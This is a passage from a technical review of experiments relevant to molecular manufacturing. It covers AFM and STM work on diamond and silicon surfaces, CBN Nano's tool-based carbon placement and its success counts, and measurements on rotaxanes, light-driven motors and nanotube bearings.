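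In the simulation, the tip also stretched the pair it was imaging. As the tip approached from above, the pair lengthened from 1.39 to 1.55 ångströms, roughly from a benzene-like bond to a single bond. As the tip moved across, the pair stretched by at most 0.16 ångströms, much too little to explain the image by itself. Letting the tip's atoms move raised the simulated spacing to 2.39 ångströms, at the edge of the measured range, so the data are not enough to determine how flexible the tip was.

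This explanation is convincing, partly because the same microscope gave the right spacing for hydrogen, where no bond forms. However, the carbon pair's length of 1.39 ångströms is still a calculated value, which the experiment is consistent with but did not measure directly. A model trained on the raw image without the theory of the tip would learn a badly wrong bond length.

The tip swung nearly 200 ångströms either side of its midpoint, so if Zhang and colleagues are right, it made and broke a silicon–carbon bond on every cycle, about 160,000 times a second. This is mechanical chemistry at a chosen atom of diamond, but only in a narrow sense, because the bond always broke and the tip left nothing behind. They suggest that the same force could be used to identify foreign atoms and move atoms, as AFM groups have done on other surfaces, but they did not try it.

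### Defects, one at a time

A builder also needs to know what else is on the surface. Sung and colleagues studied hydrogen-terminated diamond for a different purpose, quantum devices that depend on nitrogen atoms just below the surface. They simulated how 25 possible defects would look in an STM and compared the results with the spots in their own STM images.

The team matched nine kinds of defect, including missing carbon atoms, single dangling bonds and various small hydrocarbon groups. After heating to 723 K, about three quarters of the defects looked like doughnuts, each with a bright spot in a dark ring. The team identified most of these as CH₂ groups, each bridging a pair of surface carbons. At 823 K there were fewer doughnuts and many more bright spots, probably because hydrogen had started to leave the surface. It seemed to leave defects more readily than the ordinary rows.

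Some matches are less certain. The simulations made dark features too deep, by more than an ångström for a missing carbon pair, which the team attributes to real tips being blunter than simulated ones. For one defect, a CH₂ group attached to the surface, neither the height nor the width fitted, and the team says it may have misidentified the defect. Some rarer defects remain unidentified. These results are still better than those from earlier X-ray spectroscopy, which averages over a wide area. Researchers had combined such spectra with DFT and found dozens of defects that could explain the signal, but could not tell which were present.

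### What growth from vapour supplies

Growth from gas has added far more carbon to diamond than any other laboratory method that works on its surface. In chemical vapour deposition (CVD), microwaves or a hot wire break up hydrogen and a little methane, and the fragments build new diamond on a heated crystal. The Tokyo team grew its film this way, adding about 400 nanometres to a crystal three millimetres square in four hours at 800 °C. The film contains about 6 × 10¹⁷ carbon atoms and grew by roughly one atomic layer every three seconds.

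Growers can measure how the growth rate depends on temperature and gas mixture, and how rough or impure the diamond is. Theorists have used such data to work out a likely sequence of reactions for the (100) face. In this sequence, a methyl radical (CH₃) attaches to the surface and then inserts between a pair of carbon atoms to form a CH₂ bridge. A second methyl radical then joins it to start a new layer. Sung and colleagues found a defect matching each stage: the attached CH₃, the CH₂ bridge and a two-carbon group, C₂H₂. Their images support the accepted sequence, although they show groups left on the surface when growth stopped, not the reactions themselves.

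Researchers have also measured bulk diamond's stiffness, atomic spacing, vibrations and cohesive energy. An engineer could use these measurements to calculate how a finished diamond bearing would bend or heat up, and a chemist could use them to check a computational method, but they provide very little information about how to attach each atom when building the bearing.

Growth data come closer, but a growth rate is a total over about 10¹⁴ surface sites, and different sets of reactions can give the same total. If one carbon in a thousand bonded incorrectly, the growth rate would hardly change, but a machine that placed a thousand carbons with that error rate would finish without a mistake only 37% of the time.

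Growth also repairs many of its mistakes, because atomic hydrogen in the gas strips off badly bonded carbon and more methyl keeps arriving. The heat lets a growing film follow reaction routes that are closed in the cold. A reaction with a barrier of 1 eV, which is very slow at room temperature, happens about 200 million times a second at 800 °C. Finally, a methyl radical arrives unattached, whereas a molecular tool has to release its carbon. Drexler's sequence depends on the carbon staying on the surface when the tool withdraws, a step that vapour growth does not include.

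### No carbon placed on diamond so far

No one appears to have published a report of placing carbon at a chosen site on diamond with a tool. Sung and colleagues came fairly close to positional chemistry when they used the STM tip to alter individual defects, but this changed groups already on the surface and did not add a new building block.

The 2026 experiments that placed carbon at chosen positions used silicon. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) covers hydrogen-terminated silicon, and *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) covers bare silicon. Both papers come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Damian Allis, one of its principal scientists, writes in an author biography on his page *Frontiers of Longevity Science* that the company has resolved the field's long feasibility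 debate, but that claim is premature for diamond.

Silicon is a sensible place to start because it has the same crystal structure as diamond and its (001) face also has rows of paired atoms, but the two surfaces can behave quite differently. On silicon, microscopists sometimes see a defect in which two neighbouring pairs have each lost one atom. Zhang and colleagues never saw it on diamond, where they found only whole pairs missing. They calculated that forming this defect takes more energy than losing a whole pair, by 1.2 eV on silicon and 5.7 eV on diamond. A model trained only on silicon defects could easily predict a defect that diamond almost never forms.

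## Chemical reactions carried out by positioning single molecules

Experimenters have moved single atoms on metal and silicon surfaces since 1990. For most of that time, they did not know exactly which atoms formed the end of their microscope tips. CBN Nano Technologies has tried to solve this by using a molecule of known structure as the working end of the microscope. Between December 2025 and June 2026, it reported 739 attempted reactions with such molecules, all on silicon.

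### Sliding, electric current and force

Papers use the phrase "atom manipulation" for several different operations. In sliding, the tip drags an atom along the surface without breaking a strong bond. Eigler and Schweizer moved their xenon atoms this way in 1990. The tip attracted each atom just enough to pull it across the nickel, and the atom stayed behind when the tip withdrew.

In electrically driven reactions, tunnelling electrons or a strong electric field supply the energy to break a bond. Since the 1990s, experimenters have used electrons to knock chosen hydrogen atoms off hydrogen-terminated silicon (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025, *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*). They then let in a gas that reacts only at the bare sites. Physicists have used this method to build transistors around single phosphorus atoms. However,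 the gas molecules arrive at random angles, and atomically precise placement has worked for only a few elements, including phosphorus and arsenic.

In 2000, Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used electrons to cut the iodine off two iodobenzene molecules on a copper surface, slid the remaining rings together, and used electrons again to join them. This made a new carbon–carbon bond at a chosen place, but the molecules had to lie flat on a metal.

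In mechanically driven work, the experimenter applies no voltage and relies only on the tip's position. In 2003, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues pressed an AFM tip gently into cold silicon and removed one selected atom without disturbing its neighbours. They also put a single atom back into a vacancy. In 2008, Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues worked at room temperature on silicon covered with a layer of tin. Pushing the tip against a tin atom could swap it with a silicon atom from the tip, and they used these swaps to write "Si" on the surface.

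Taleana Huff and colleagues came closer to using a known reactant in 2017. They used a voltage to pick up one hydrogen atom with the end of an AFM tip, set the voltage to zero, and pressed the hydrogen against a dangling bond on silicon, where it formed a covalent bond. Huff later joined CBN and is an author of its papers.

The author biography on *Frontiers of Longevity Science* lists silicon removal among CBN's "first instances" of mechanosynthesis, but Oyabu's group had removed single silicon atoms by force alone 23 years earlier. CBN's advance is knowing what the tool is made of. Barrera and colleagues write that even conventional tips with a known group attached have not given reproducible covalent reactions at zero voltage. Huff's hydrogen-carrying tip is arguably an exception, though it could deliver only hydrogen.

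### Turning the microscope around

CBN grew out of Nanofactory Corporation, which the Canadian Bank Note Company acquired in 2017. Freitas and Merkle co-authored CBN's experimental papers, and the Canadian government paid part of the cost. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a post on a CBN scientist's website, describes an early tool with four identical arms around a germanium atom. Three arms bind to silicon, and the fourth points away from it, where it can donate a carbon atom with two hydrogens.

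The later experiments use inverted-mode STM. A normal STM scans a sharp tip over a flat sample, whereas CBN's microscope scans a flat probe over a sample dotted with sharp molecules. The reactions take place on the probe.

To make a probe, CBN etches a pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall into silicon, with a point less than 20 nanometres in radius. Heating the probe at 1,200 °C for five minutes blunts the point to a radius of about a micrometre and leaves a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres across, with the same rows of paired atoms as any silicon (001) surface. This terrace is the build site, and CBN can renew it by heating the probe again, which it has done at least a dozen times with one probe. An earlier method, which grew a crystalline tip inside the microscope, took from a few hours to a month.

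The main tool molecule has an adamantane cage with a germanium atom in place of one carbon. Its three short legs react with the silicon sample and are meant to hold the cage upright. Two carbon atoms and a protective iodine atom sit on top, attached to the germanium. CBN evaporates the molecules onto the sample sparsely enough that most stand well apart.

When the probe passes over an upright molecule, nearly all the current flows through that molecule because it is the closest point on the sample, so the microscope records the shape of the probe. Each upright molecule produces its own image of the same terrace on the probe, so moving the probe to a different molecule is like fitting a new tip. The probe and sample surfaces have to be nearly parallel, since a tilt of even a degree can hide the top terrace.

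A reaction then goes as follows:

1. The operator images the target area with a molecule that still has its iodine.
2. Away from the target, the operator raises the voltage to around 4 volts until the iodine comes off. This leaves a two-carbon radical on top of the tool.
3. The operator lines the radical up with the target, sets the voltage to zero and switches off the circuit that normally controls the height.
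4. The probe moves towards the molecule by a set distance and back again, and the operator takes another image. If nothing has changed, the next approach goes 50 picometres (0.05 nanometres) deeper.
5. When the height and sharpness of the image change together, the operator moves the probe to a fresh molecule and uses that to image the product.

Using fresh molecules makes the last step much more informative than it would be with an ordinary microscope. A change in the image could come from the build site, the tool or both. Imaging with a second tool that took no part in the reaction distinguishes changes in the build site from changes in the first tool.

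The loss of the iodine has good independent support. Ultraviolet light breaks carbon–iodine bonds, and when Barrera and colleagues shone it on a sample, many of the molecules began to give the same taller, blurrier images as those treated with a voltage. The procedure still uses voltage to remove the iodine and, in some experiments, to prepare the build site, so only the transfer itself is mechanical.

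### How an approach starts a reaction

Barrera and colleagues explain the mechanism with the simplest case, a hydrogen atom between a silicon atom on the probe and the carbon radical on the tool. The microscope fixes the gap between the silicon and the carbon, and the hydrogen can sit close to either one. According to their DFT calculation, the hydrogen has about 2 eV less energy near the carbon, but when the gap is wide it would have to cross a barrier of about 1.2 eV to get there. As the gap narrows, the two low-energy positions move closer together and the barrier shrinks, until at some separation it disappears.

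The experiment ran at 4.4 K, where kT is only 0.0004 eV. At the usual attempt frequency of 10¹³ per second, heat would take about a second to carry an atom over a barrier of 0.01 eV. The approach therefore has to remove nearly the whole barrier. Hydrogen is light enough to tunnel through the rest, so it probably jumps slightly before the calculated barrier reaches zero.

The low temperature that prevents the reaction before the reactants are brought together also prevents many side reactions. The result supports Drexler's argument that positioning molecules can determine which reaction occurs, although the conditions are far more restrictive than those of a working factory.

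### Removing hydrogen

In December 2025, Barrera and colleagues reported removing a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 attempts. In the remaining attempt, the tool broke between two approaches, and the next approach went so deep that it stripped hydrogen from a large area of the probe.

The tool removed one hydrogen and nothing else in 27 of 28 attempts, but according to their supplement, it removed the intended hydrogen in only 20 of the 28, or 71%. In a second series, they tried to remove another hydrogen directly across the trench from the first. All 24 attempts removed one atom, and 21 removed the intended one. Over both series, the tool removed the intended atom in 41 of 52 attempts, or 79%.

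Aiming is difficult because the tool's images become blurrier once the iodine is gone. They still show rows, but not the individual pairs of atoms within each row, which are only 0.38 nanometres apart. The operator has to work out the target's position from the earlier, sharper image and correct for drift. Some of the misses may have happened after the reaction, since a dangling bond can hop to the other atom of its pair while the microscope scans it. Barrera and colleagues found that they could sometimes move the bond back by scanning again.

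### Placing carbon

In May 2026, Cowie and colleagues reported an operation in which the tool transfers its two carbon atoms to the surface, whereas hydrogen removal adds nothing to it.

The researchers first used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogens on opposite sides of a trench, then brought the tool up beneath the middle of the trench. In their simulation, the tool's outer carbon bonds to one of the two exposed silicon atoms. Separating the surfaces then strains the bond between germanium and carbon, the new bond between carbon and silicon, and the bonds holding the silicon in the crystal. If the germanium bond breaks first, both carbons stay on the probe. They stand upright briefly, then lean across the trench and bond to the silicon on the other side.

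Drexler's carbon-placing tool had to meet the same condition. CBN's calculations put the germanium and silicon bonds too close in energy to predict which would break first, but in practice the germanium bond nearly always did. The two carbons ended up across the trench in 184 of 197 attempts. This result is a counterexample to Smalley's "sticky fingers" argument, at least for this tool and surface.

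The team then built outwards from that first unit, placing a second pair of carbons beside it in 71 of 73 attempts. Aiming a tool at one of the existing pairs instead of at bare silicon joined carbon to carbon and made a chain of four in 45 of 49 attempts. Lengthening the other pair in the same way worked in 27 of 32. Each count covers only attempts that began with the previous stage correctly finished, so the chance of completing all four steps in a row would be about 70%.

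Twenty-four of the 351 attempts failed. In nine of them, the tool took a hydrogen atom from the surrounding surface instead of leaving its carbon. Eleven produced isolated features that the team could not explain. Only one attempt seems to have pulled out a silicon atom. The last step also produced the same unintended carbon structure more than once. The team has proposed two routes to it but does not yet have the evidence to choose between them.

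The largest pattern was an X made of nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms. The longest continuous chain was four carbons, and every pattern was a single layer on the silicon. The patterns lasted for days to weeks under the microscope at 4 K.

STM images do not directly identify these products, so Cowie and colleagues infer the identity of the two-carbon unit from several kinds of evidence. The tool's image changes as they expect when it loses its carbon, the product sits in the trench, where no known silicon defect does, and a simulated image closely matches the real one. They also cite the same structure made by a different method, in which electrons strip hydrogen from acetylene or ethylene on bare silicon. But their source is another CBN manuscript, still in preparation when the May paper appeared, so it is not confirmation from outside CBN.

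The identification of the four-carbon chain is less certain. The simulated image contains a dark line that the real image lacks, which the team attributes to limited resolution. No one had reported this structure before, and the case for it depends partly on a calculation that the alternatives are at least 2 eV higher in energy. Several lines of evidence agree, which makes both assignments plausible, but measuring the product's vibrations would test them more directly.

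### Bare silicon and a second tool

In June 2026, CBN reported using the same germanium tool on silicon without hydrogen (*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*). Every atom on such a surface is reactive, and the tool was much less predictable. When aimed at the centre of a silicon pair, it left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, or 54%. That figure includes all three arrangements of carbon that the team saw. Many of the other attempts pulled a silicon atom out of the surface.

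This is strong evidence that preparing the site matters as much as designing the tool. On hydrogen-terminated silicon, the two exposed atoms were almost the only places where carbon could bond, so small errors in aim did not change where it settled. On bare silicon, the team could rarely carry a planned arrangement beyond about five operations.

The surface also rearranged itself. A single missing silicon atom made the neighbouring pairs flicker between several arrangements, even at 4 K. When the tool removed one atom from each of two facing pairs in neighbouring rows, the two remaining atoms moved together and formed a new pair across the trench. The nearby atoms responded, as Smalley had predicted, but they often responded the same way each time, and the team could use the result.

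To remove silicon reliably, CBN made a second tool with carbon in place of the germanium atom. It removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K, and never left its carbon atom behind. The 77 K result is more impressive because heat at that temperature can carry atoms over barriers of about 0.2 eV within a second, which could have allowed many side reactions that are blocked at 4 K.

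*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* attributes the improvement to exchanging a single atom. This is plausible, because the carbon–carbon bond in the new tool is stronger than the germanium–carbon bond it replaced. However, the new tool also had shorter legs, so the experiment did not test the exchange by itself. The team found that leg length made no difference to the images, but that does not show whether it affects the reactions.

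Some removals counted as successes were still imperfect, because the tool removed one silicon atom but also knocked a second one loose onto the surface. The team used another tool to take the loose atom away, a simple form of error correction. It also cut an L-shaped pit of about ten atoms through repeated removals at 77 K.

### The counts together

The table lists each series that makes up the total of 739. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate, calculated with Wilson's method, which CBN also uses in its papers.

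| Reported | Surface | Result counted | Successes | Rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Hydrogen-terminated | One hydrogen removed | 27 of 28 | 96% | 82–99% |
| May 2026 | Hydrogen-terminated, patterned | First carbon pair placed | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| May 2026 | Same | Second pair placed beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| May 2026 | Same | One pair extended to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
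| May 2026 | Same | Other pair extended to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |
| June 2026 | Bare | Carbon pair left in any arrangement | 107 of 197 | 54% | 47–61% |
| June 2026 | Bare, 4 K, second tool | Silicon removed | 63 of 63 | 100% | 94–100% |
| June 2026 | Bare, 77 K, second tool | Silicon removed | 100 of 100 | 100% | 96–100% |

Two of the series have 197 attempts each, apparently by coincidence, since they used different surfaces and had very different results. The table excludes the 24 attempts to remove a second hydrogen, which would raise the total to 763.

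The series count different things, so an overall success rate would mean little. They also all start from a tool that already works. CBN chooses molecules that give a clear image, and only some molecules image a hydrogen-terminated probe well, for reasons Barrera and colleagues do not yet understand. Other molecules stop working during a scan. Each tool molecule performs one reaction, and CBN has not reported reloading one after use.

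The 739 attempts cover a very narrow range of conditions. They involve two tools, both with the same two-carbon radical at the working end, and one face of one crystal. All but 100 took place at about 4 K, and the tool always moved straight up and down. The repetition has produced the first good estimates of how often such reactions fail. But a model trained on these results would have almost no examples of how a different reactive group, a tilted approach or a carbon surface changes the outcome.

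### Publication, replication and access

No journal appears to have published any of the three experimental papers. The conference abstract *Mechanosynthetic, atom-by-atom fabrication based on inverted-mode scanning tunneling microscopy and molecular tools*, by Blue, Ahmed and colleagues, lists the December paper and the earlier one on tool molecules as submitted for peer review. Thanabalasingam's *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM* (2026), the abstract for a talk in late June 2026, still lists the December paper as submitted. In July, Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) described the May paper as "pre-publication".

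No other laboratory appears to have repeated the reactions, and *Mechanosynthesis* lists independent replication among the open questions. Everyone who wrote the June paper works or has worked for CBN, which wants to sell the technology and has filed patents on it. The company already owns a granted Canadian patent, *Improved Systems and Methods for Mechanosynthesis*, by Freitas, Merkle and colleagues.

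CBN treats the data behind the June experiments as its intellectual property and has not released them, though it invites "reasonable, academic requests". The papers give only totals and selected images. Barrera and colleagues report that the depth needed to remove a hydrogen varied from one attempt to the next, possibly because of nearby defects, neighbouring molecules or the tilt between the surfaces. With the depth, position and images for every attempt, outsiders could look for the cause and check how CBN classified doubtful products.

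The company has been more open about its methods. The December paper explains how to etch and heat the probes, coat them with hydrogen and deposit the molecules, and the June paper includes a full synthesis of the second tool. A well-equipped surface science group could try to replicate the work without CBN's data, although it would need to make the unusual molecules and adapt its microscope.

Until someone does, the exact rates are provisional. The central finding, that a designed molecule can transfer atoms to or from a chosen area of silicon at zero voltage, is more secure because it agrees with earlier force-driven experiments by other groups, and because CBN has reported its misses and unexplained products along with its successes.

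CBN's next experiments are likely to involve carbon groups that also contain hydrogen, C₂H and C₂H₂, according to *Mechanosynthesis*. Unlike a bare pair of carbons, C₂H has two different ends, so the tool would have to control which way round it lands. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that manipulates individual molecules to build materials with atomic precision. If similar software could run CBN's cycle of approaching, retracting and imaging, a laboratory could make far more attempts and record every one in the same format.

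## Measurements on synthetic molecular machines and their parts

CBN's products stay where the tool put them, so data on molecules with moving parts come from another branch of chemistry, in which researchers make such molecules by ordinary reactions in solution. Jean-Pierre Sauvage, Fraser Stoddart and Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for starting this branch. The molecules contain no protein, and researchers have directly measured the force, speed or energy of a few of them.

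### A ring on an axle

A rotaxane is a ring-shaped molecule threaded onto a rod-shaped one, with a bulky group at each end of the rod to stop the ring from slipping off. No chemical bond joins the two, so the ring can slide. In the rotaxane that physicists have studied most closely, the rod has two sites where the ring can bind. Each site can form up to four hydrogen bonds with the ring. These bonds are weak attractions between a hydrogen atom on one part and an oxygen atom on the other. One site binds more strongly, and the ring is there more than 95% of the time.

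In *A single synthetic small molecule that generates force against a load*, Lussis, Svaldo Lanero and colleagues (2011) measured the force with which the ring returns to this site. They fixed the axle to a gold surface, attached a long polymer chain to the ring, and caught the chain with the tip of an AFM. Raising the tip pulled the ring about 4 nanometres along the axle to the weaker site. When they relaxed the pull, the ring moved back against a load of 30 piconewtons (pN), or 0.03 nanonewtons. Protein motors produce similar forces, while the attraction that the Tokyo group measured between a silicon tip and bare diamond was about 90 times as large.

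Random thermal motion jiggles the ring along the axle until hydrogen bonds at the stronger site hold it. The molecule works more like a spring than an engine, because the experimenters first had to pull the ring away from that site.

Random motion also changes the work from one pull to the next, and some energy always escapes as heat. To find the energy stored in the binding itself, the team used the Crooks fluctuation theorem:

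P_pull(W) / P_return(W) = exp[(W − ΔG) / kT]

P_pull(W) is the probability that pulling the ring away takes an amount of work W, and P_return(W) is the probability that the ring delivers the same amount on its way back. The two probabilities are equal when W equals ΔG, the free-energy difference between the sites. *Forces in mechanically interlocked materials* (Ganbaatar, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened at 9.3 ± 2.3 kT, or about 5.5 kcal/mol. This value closely matches the difference in binding energy between the two sites, so the molecule turned nearly all the available energy into work.

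An earlier experiment by Stoddart and others is weaker evidence. They pulled a ring off the end of its axle and estimated that a chemical change in the axle could supply up to 65 kcal/mol, but 46 kcal/mol of that came from a calculation. The ring could not go back on, so they could not compare the pull with its reverse.

In later measurements on the first rotaxane, Sluysmans, Lussis and colleagues (2021, *Real-Time Fluctuations in Single-Molecule Rotaxane Experiments Reveal an Intermediate Weak Binding State*) unexpectedly found that the ring often pauses halfway along the axle, probably because it forms weak hydrogen bonds with two oxygen atoms there. Other methods have difficulty detecting bonds this weak.

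Experiments of this kind can produce a lot of data once the molecule is ready. *Dynamics of individual molecular shuttles under mechanical force* (Naranjo, Lemishko and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of a similar rotaxane in water using optical tweezers, which hold a microscopic bead in a focused laser beam. Strands of DNA connected the rotaxane to the beads. The team recorded an average of 400 ring movements in each of 24 molecules, or about 9,600 in all. At a pull of roughly 8.5 pN, the ring spent equal time at the two sites. The energy barrier was not midway between them, and the measured energy profile differed considerably from the idealised ones in theoretical papers.

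Preparing the molecule takes much longer. Europhysics News (2013) describes the 30 pN measurement as the result of eight years of collaboration between the group that measured the force, the one that made the rotaxane and the one that attached the polymer chain.

The measured values also depend heavily on the solvent. At the same pulling rate, the force needed to free the ring was about 27 pN in one organic solvent and 45 pN in another. In water it was under 9 pN, yet Naranjo and colleagues obtained a free-energy difference of 19 kT, twice the earlier value. The two energies are hard to compare, even though the docking sites are the same, because Naranjo and colleagues used a much longer axle and had to subtract the energy of stretching it and the DNA.

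### A motor driven by light

Feringa's rotary motors consist of two bulky halves joined by a carbon–carbon double bond. The pi part of this bond resists twisting, as the first section explained. When the molecule absorbs light, that resistance briefly disappears, and one half can swing around to a strained position on the other side. Heat then lets the bulky groups slip past each other into a relaxed position. Slipping forward has a much lower barrier than twisting back, so the motor keeps turning the same way. A second absorption and a second slip complete the turn (Tu, Danowski and colleagues, 2026, *Strategies towards designing visible and near-infrared light driven molecular motors*).

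Chemists can change the speed by making the groups more or less crowded. *Phototriggered Complex Motion by Programmable Construction of Light-Driven Molecular Motors* gives a rotation time of around one minute at room temperature for one common type. *Ultrafast Excited State Dynamics in a First Generation Photomolecular Motor* puts the fastest at up to a million turns a second. Under the rate formula from the first section, those speeds correspond to barriers of about 0.9 and 0.4 eV.

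The higher figure is an upper limit set by the slipping step. Each turn also needs two successful absorptions of light. In violet light as intense as full sunlight, a typical motor molecule would absorb fewer than ten photons a second, so it could turn only a few times a second, however low its barrier was.

Light also damages the motors. Tu and colleagues list stability under light among the field's remaining problems, along with getting useful work out of the rotation. Most of these motors need ultraviolet light, which does more harm than visible light. This is one reason chemists are redesigning them to run on longer wavelengths.

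Direct measurements of the force are very recent. The preprint *Interrogating a single light-driven rotary molecular motor with force* describes holding one motor under a mechanical load while ultraviolet light drove it. This gave a direct measurement of the operating force, which earlier researchers could only calculate or infer. In *Probing the free rotary oscillations around a single ruthenium atom*, Li, Gisbert and colleagues (2026) measured the work needed to stop a five-armed rotor from turning about a metal atom. They note that chemists have made many rotary molecules but disclosed little about how well they perform.

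### Nested nanotubes

A set of nested carbon nanotubes is the closest thing anyone has built to one of Drexler's bearings. Each tube is a rolled-up sheet of carbon atoms, and no covalent bonds join neighbouring tubes. Cumings and Zettl (2000), in *Low-Friction Nanoscale Linear Bearing Realized from Multiwall Carbon Nanotubes*, opened the end of the outer tubes, pulled the core out like a section of a telescope, and let go. The weak attraction between the tubes drew the core back in. Watching in an electron microscope, they saw no wear at the atomic scale after repeated cycles. According to Hall (2000), in *Low friction nanoscale linear bearings*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science* noted that Drexler had foreseen the technique.

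Cumings and Zettl put the friction at no more than about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ nN per atom. At that level, sliding an atom by one nanometre takes less than half a percent of kT. Berkeley Lab, where they worked, calculated that this limit was about 1,000 times lower than the friction in conventional micromachines. Another group pulled nested tubes apart and obtained a figure about five times higher, with smooth sliding in one sample and jerky motion in another.

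However, a per-atom figure may be the wrong way to describe this friction. Nanowerk (2013) reports that researchers pulled the inner tube out of longer nanotubes, up to a centimetre long, and found friction as low as 1 nN that hardly depended on the length pulled out. A centimetre of tube has around two billion atoms in each wall. If the friction per atom equalled the limit from 2000, the total would be about 30,000 nN. The usual explanation is that the atoms in the two walls do not line up, so forward and backward forces nearly cancel.

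Engineers have made few devices from these bearings. *Carbon Nanotube Linear Bearing Nanoswitches* (2006) describes electrical switches with a sliding inner tube that lasted for "several switching cycles". In *Carbon Nanotube Bearings in Theory and Practice*, Cook (2011) still found only a few demonstrations, and added a prototype rotor. Such devices are difficult to make partly because nanotubes grow in hot gas, where the maker has limited control over the diameter and atomic pattern of each wall.

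### Molecules assembled on surfaces

Other researchers have used microscope tips to make molecules that are too unstable to make in a flask. In 2019 Katharina Kaiser and colleagues, at IBM and the University of Oxford, made cyclocarbon, a pure-carbon ring of 18 atoms. They placed a larger molecule containing carbon and oxygen on a thin film of salt at 5 K and removed its carbon monoxide groups with voltage pulses. AFM images showed that short and long bonds alternate around the ring, which settled a question on which quantum-chemical methods had given conflicting predictions. About 13% of the attempts produced the ring. A year later, a different starting molecule raised the yield to 64%.

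Qigang Zhong and colleagues went on to join separate molecules in 2021, also on salt. They used the tip to remove halogen atoms, push the fragments together and bond them. The products included pairs in two orientations and groups of three. Hla's group had joined two rings on copper in 2000, but Zhong's group could see the individual bonds at each stage.

Both experiments used flat molecules. Shigeki Kawai and colleagues instead made graphene nanoribbons, narrow strips of carbon, with groups that project up from the surface. *AFM's Probe Used to Induce Chemical Reactions at Specific Sites* (2020), a summary from MANA, the Japanese institute where Kawai worked, describes additions at chosen sites on a single ribbon. The team removed a bromine atom with the tip and capped the exposed carbon with either another bromine atom or a fullerene, a hollow ball of 60 carbon atoms.

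Papers of this kind typically report one to about ten different products. The cyclocarbon work had a single target, and Kawai's team demonstrated two kinds of addition. Some papers give yields, but seldom for every step. CBN's two-carbon placements on silicon are unusual because the company repeated each operation dozens or hundreds of times.

Ordinary synthesis can supply more variety. *Unlocking photochemical tunability in functionalised bridged-isoindigo molecular motors* (van Beek, Guinart and colleagues, 2026) reported six new light-driven motors built on one framework. This is closer to the kind of systematic series a model could be trained on. Chemists have also brought cyclocarbon into solution. In 2025 Yueze Gao and colleagues at Oxford threaded a ring of 48 carbons through three other rings that shield it from its neighbours. Half of it remained after 92 hours at 20 °C.

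### 1.4 million molecules at rest

The Cambridge Structural Database is the largest archive of measured structures for non-biological molecules. On 1 January 2026 it held 1,431,347 structures of 1,274,034 different compounds, according to *CSD Entries* (2026), published by the CCDC, which runs the database. That is more than five times the number of entries in the Protein Data Bank, though the molecules are much smaller. The structures with three-dimensional coordinates contain 126 million atoms, or about 93 each.

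A crystal structure gives the average positions of the atoms in a molecule packed among identical copies. A chemist can use these positions to work out bond lengths, angles and the distances between neighbouring molecules. The database also contains rotaxanes. A crystal structure of the one described above could show the ring docked at one site, but not the 30 pN force or how often the ring pauses halfway. In 29% of the structures, some atoms occupy more than one position. This can be a sign of movement, but the structure alone does not show how fast the atoms moved or what force would stop them.

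An entry cites the paper describing the compound's synthesis, but the coordinates don't include the procedure or any record of failed attempts. They also contain no information about wear, because each molecule was intact when it crystallised. The archive is biased toward molecules stable enough to crystallise. CBN's tools become useful only when they lose their iodine and turn into radicals, which would normally react well before anyone could crystallise them.

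### Parts that exist only in simulations

Drexler and Ralph Merkle designed several machine parts in atomic detail during the 1990s. The table compares three of them with the nearest working equivalents.

| Part | Atoms in the design | Closest thing built |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeve bearing | 2,808 | Nested carbon nanotubes |
| Planetary gear | 3,557 | A light-driven motor linked to a second rotor |
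| Pump for neon gas | 6,165 | A molecule that threads rings onto a chain |

No one appears to have built any of these designs, or any other gear, bearing or pump of diamond-like material with every atom in a planned place. Manufacturers etch toothed wheels for watches from diamond film, but these are roughly a million times wider, and their edges are rough at the atomic scale.

The equivalents in the last column are loose. In *Locked synchronous rotor motion in a molecular motor*, the second rotor belongs to the same molecule as the motor and moves in step with it. A true gear would pass rotation to a separate axle, which Arpa and Durbeej (2025) call a "formidable challenge" for light-driven motors. The molecular pump that Stoddart's group reported in 2015 uses changes in electric charge to move rings in one direction, whereas the neon pump would have a grooved rotor turning inside a sleeve.

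Simulations can show how such parts might fail, but only in ways that the model allows. In 1997 Jie Han and colleagues at NASA simulated gears made from nanotubes with teeth of carbon and hydrogen. The gears ran at up to 50–100 billion turns a second, and above that the teeth slipped without breaking. However, the formula for the forces between the two gears included only weak attraction and repulsion. It could not represent a new covalent bond between them, so the simulation could not show whether the gears would weld together.

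### Which measurements could transfer

The geometry in the Cambridge database should transfer best. A carbon atom deep inside a diamond-like part has much the same surroundings as one in an adamantane cage, and crystals of ordinary hydrocarbons show how closely two hydrogen-covered surfaces can pack. These geometric data are enough to catch many impossible designs. They are less reliable for a tightly curved bearing shell, whose bonds would be under more strain than those in most crystals.

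The nanotube results support the more general principle that two stiff carbon surfaces can slide with very little friction if their atoms do not line up. Drexler's bearings rely on the same mismatch. But a nanotube wall is a closed sheet with no dangling bonds, while a diamond part needs a cap, such as hydrogen, on every surface atom. If a hydrogen were missing on each side of the gap, the two parts could bond and jam. We therefore can't use the measured friction to estimate friction in a diamond bearing, and the absence of wear in nanotubes is only mildly encouraging.

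Forces and speeds measured on rotaxanes and motors are a poor guide to stiff machines in a vacuum, because they depend on the solvent, on flexible parts and on particular hydrogen bonds or crowded groups that such machines would lack. Ganbaatar and colleagues warn that the force needed to break even one type of interaction can vary tenfold with the solvent, the speed and direction of pulling, and the way the molecule is attached. The experimental methods are more useful. If someone made a diamond-like bearing and attached handles to it, the same pulling cycles could measure how much energy it loses.

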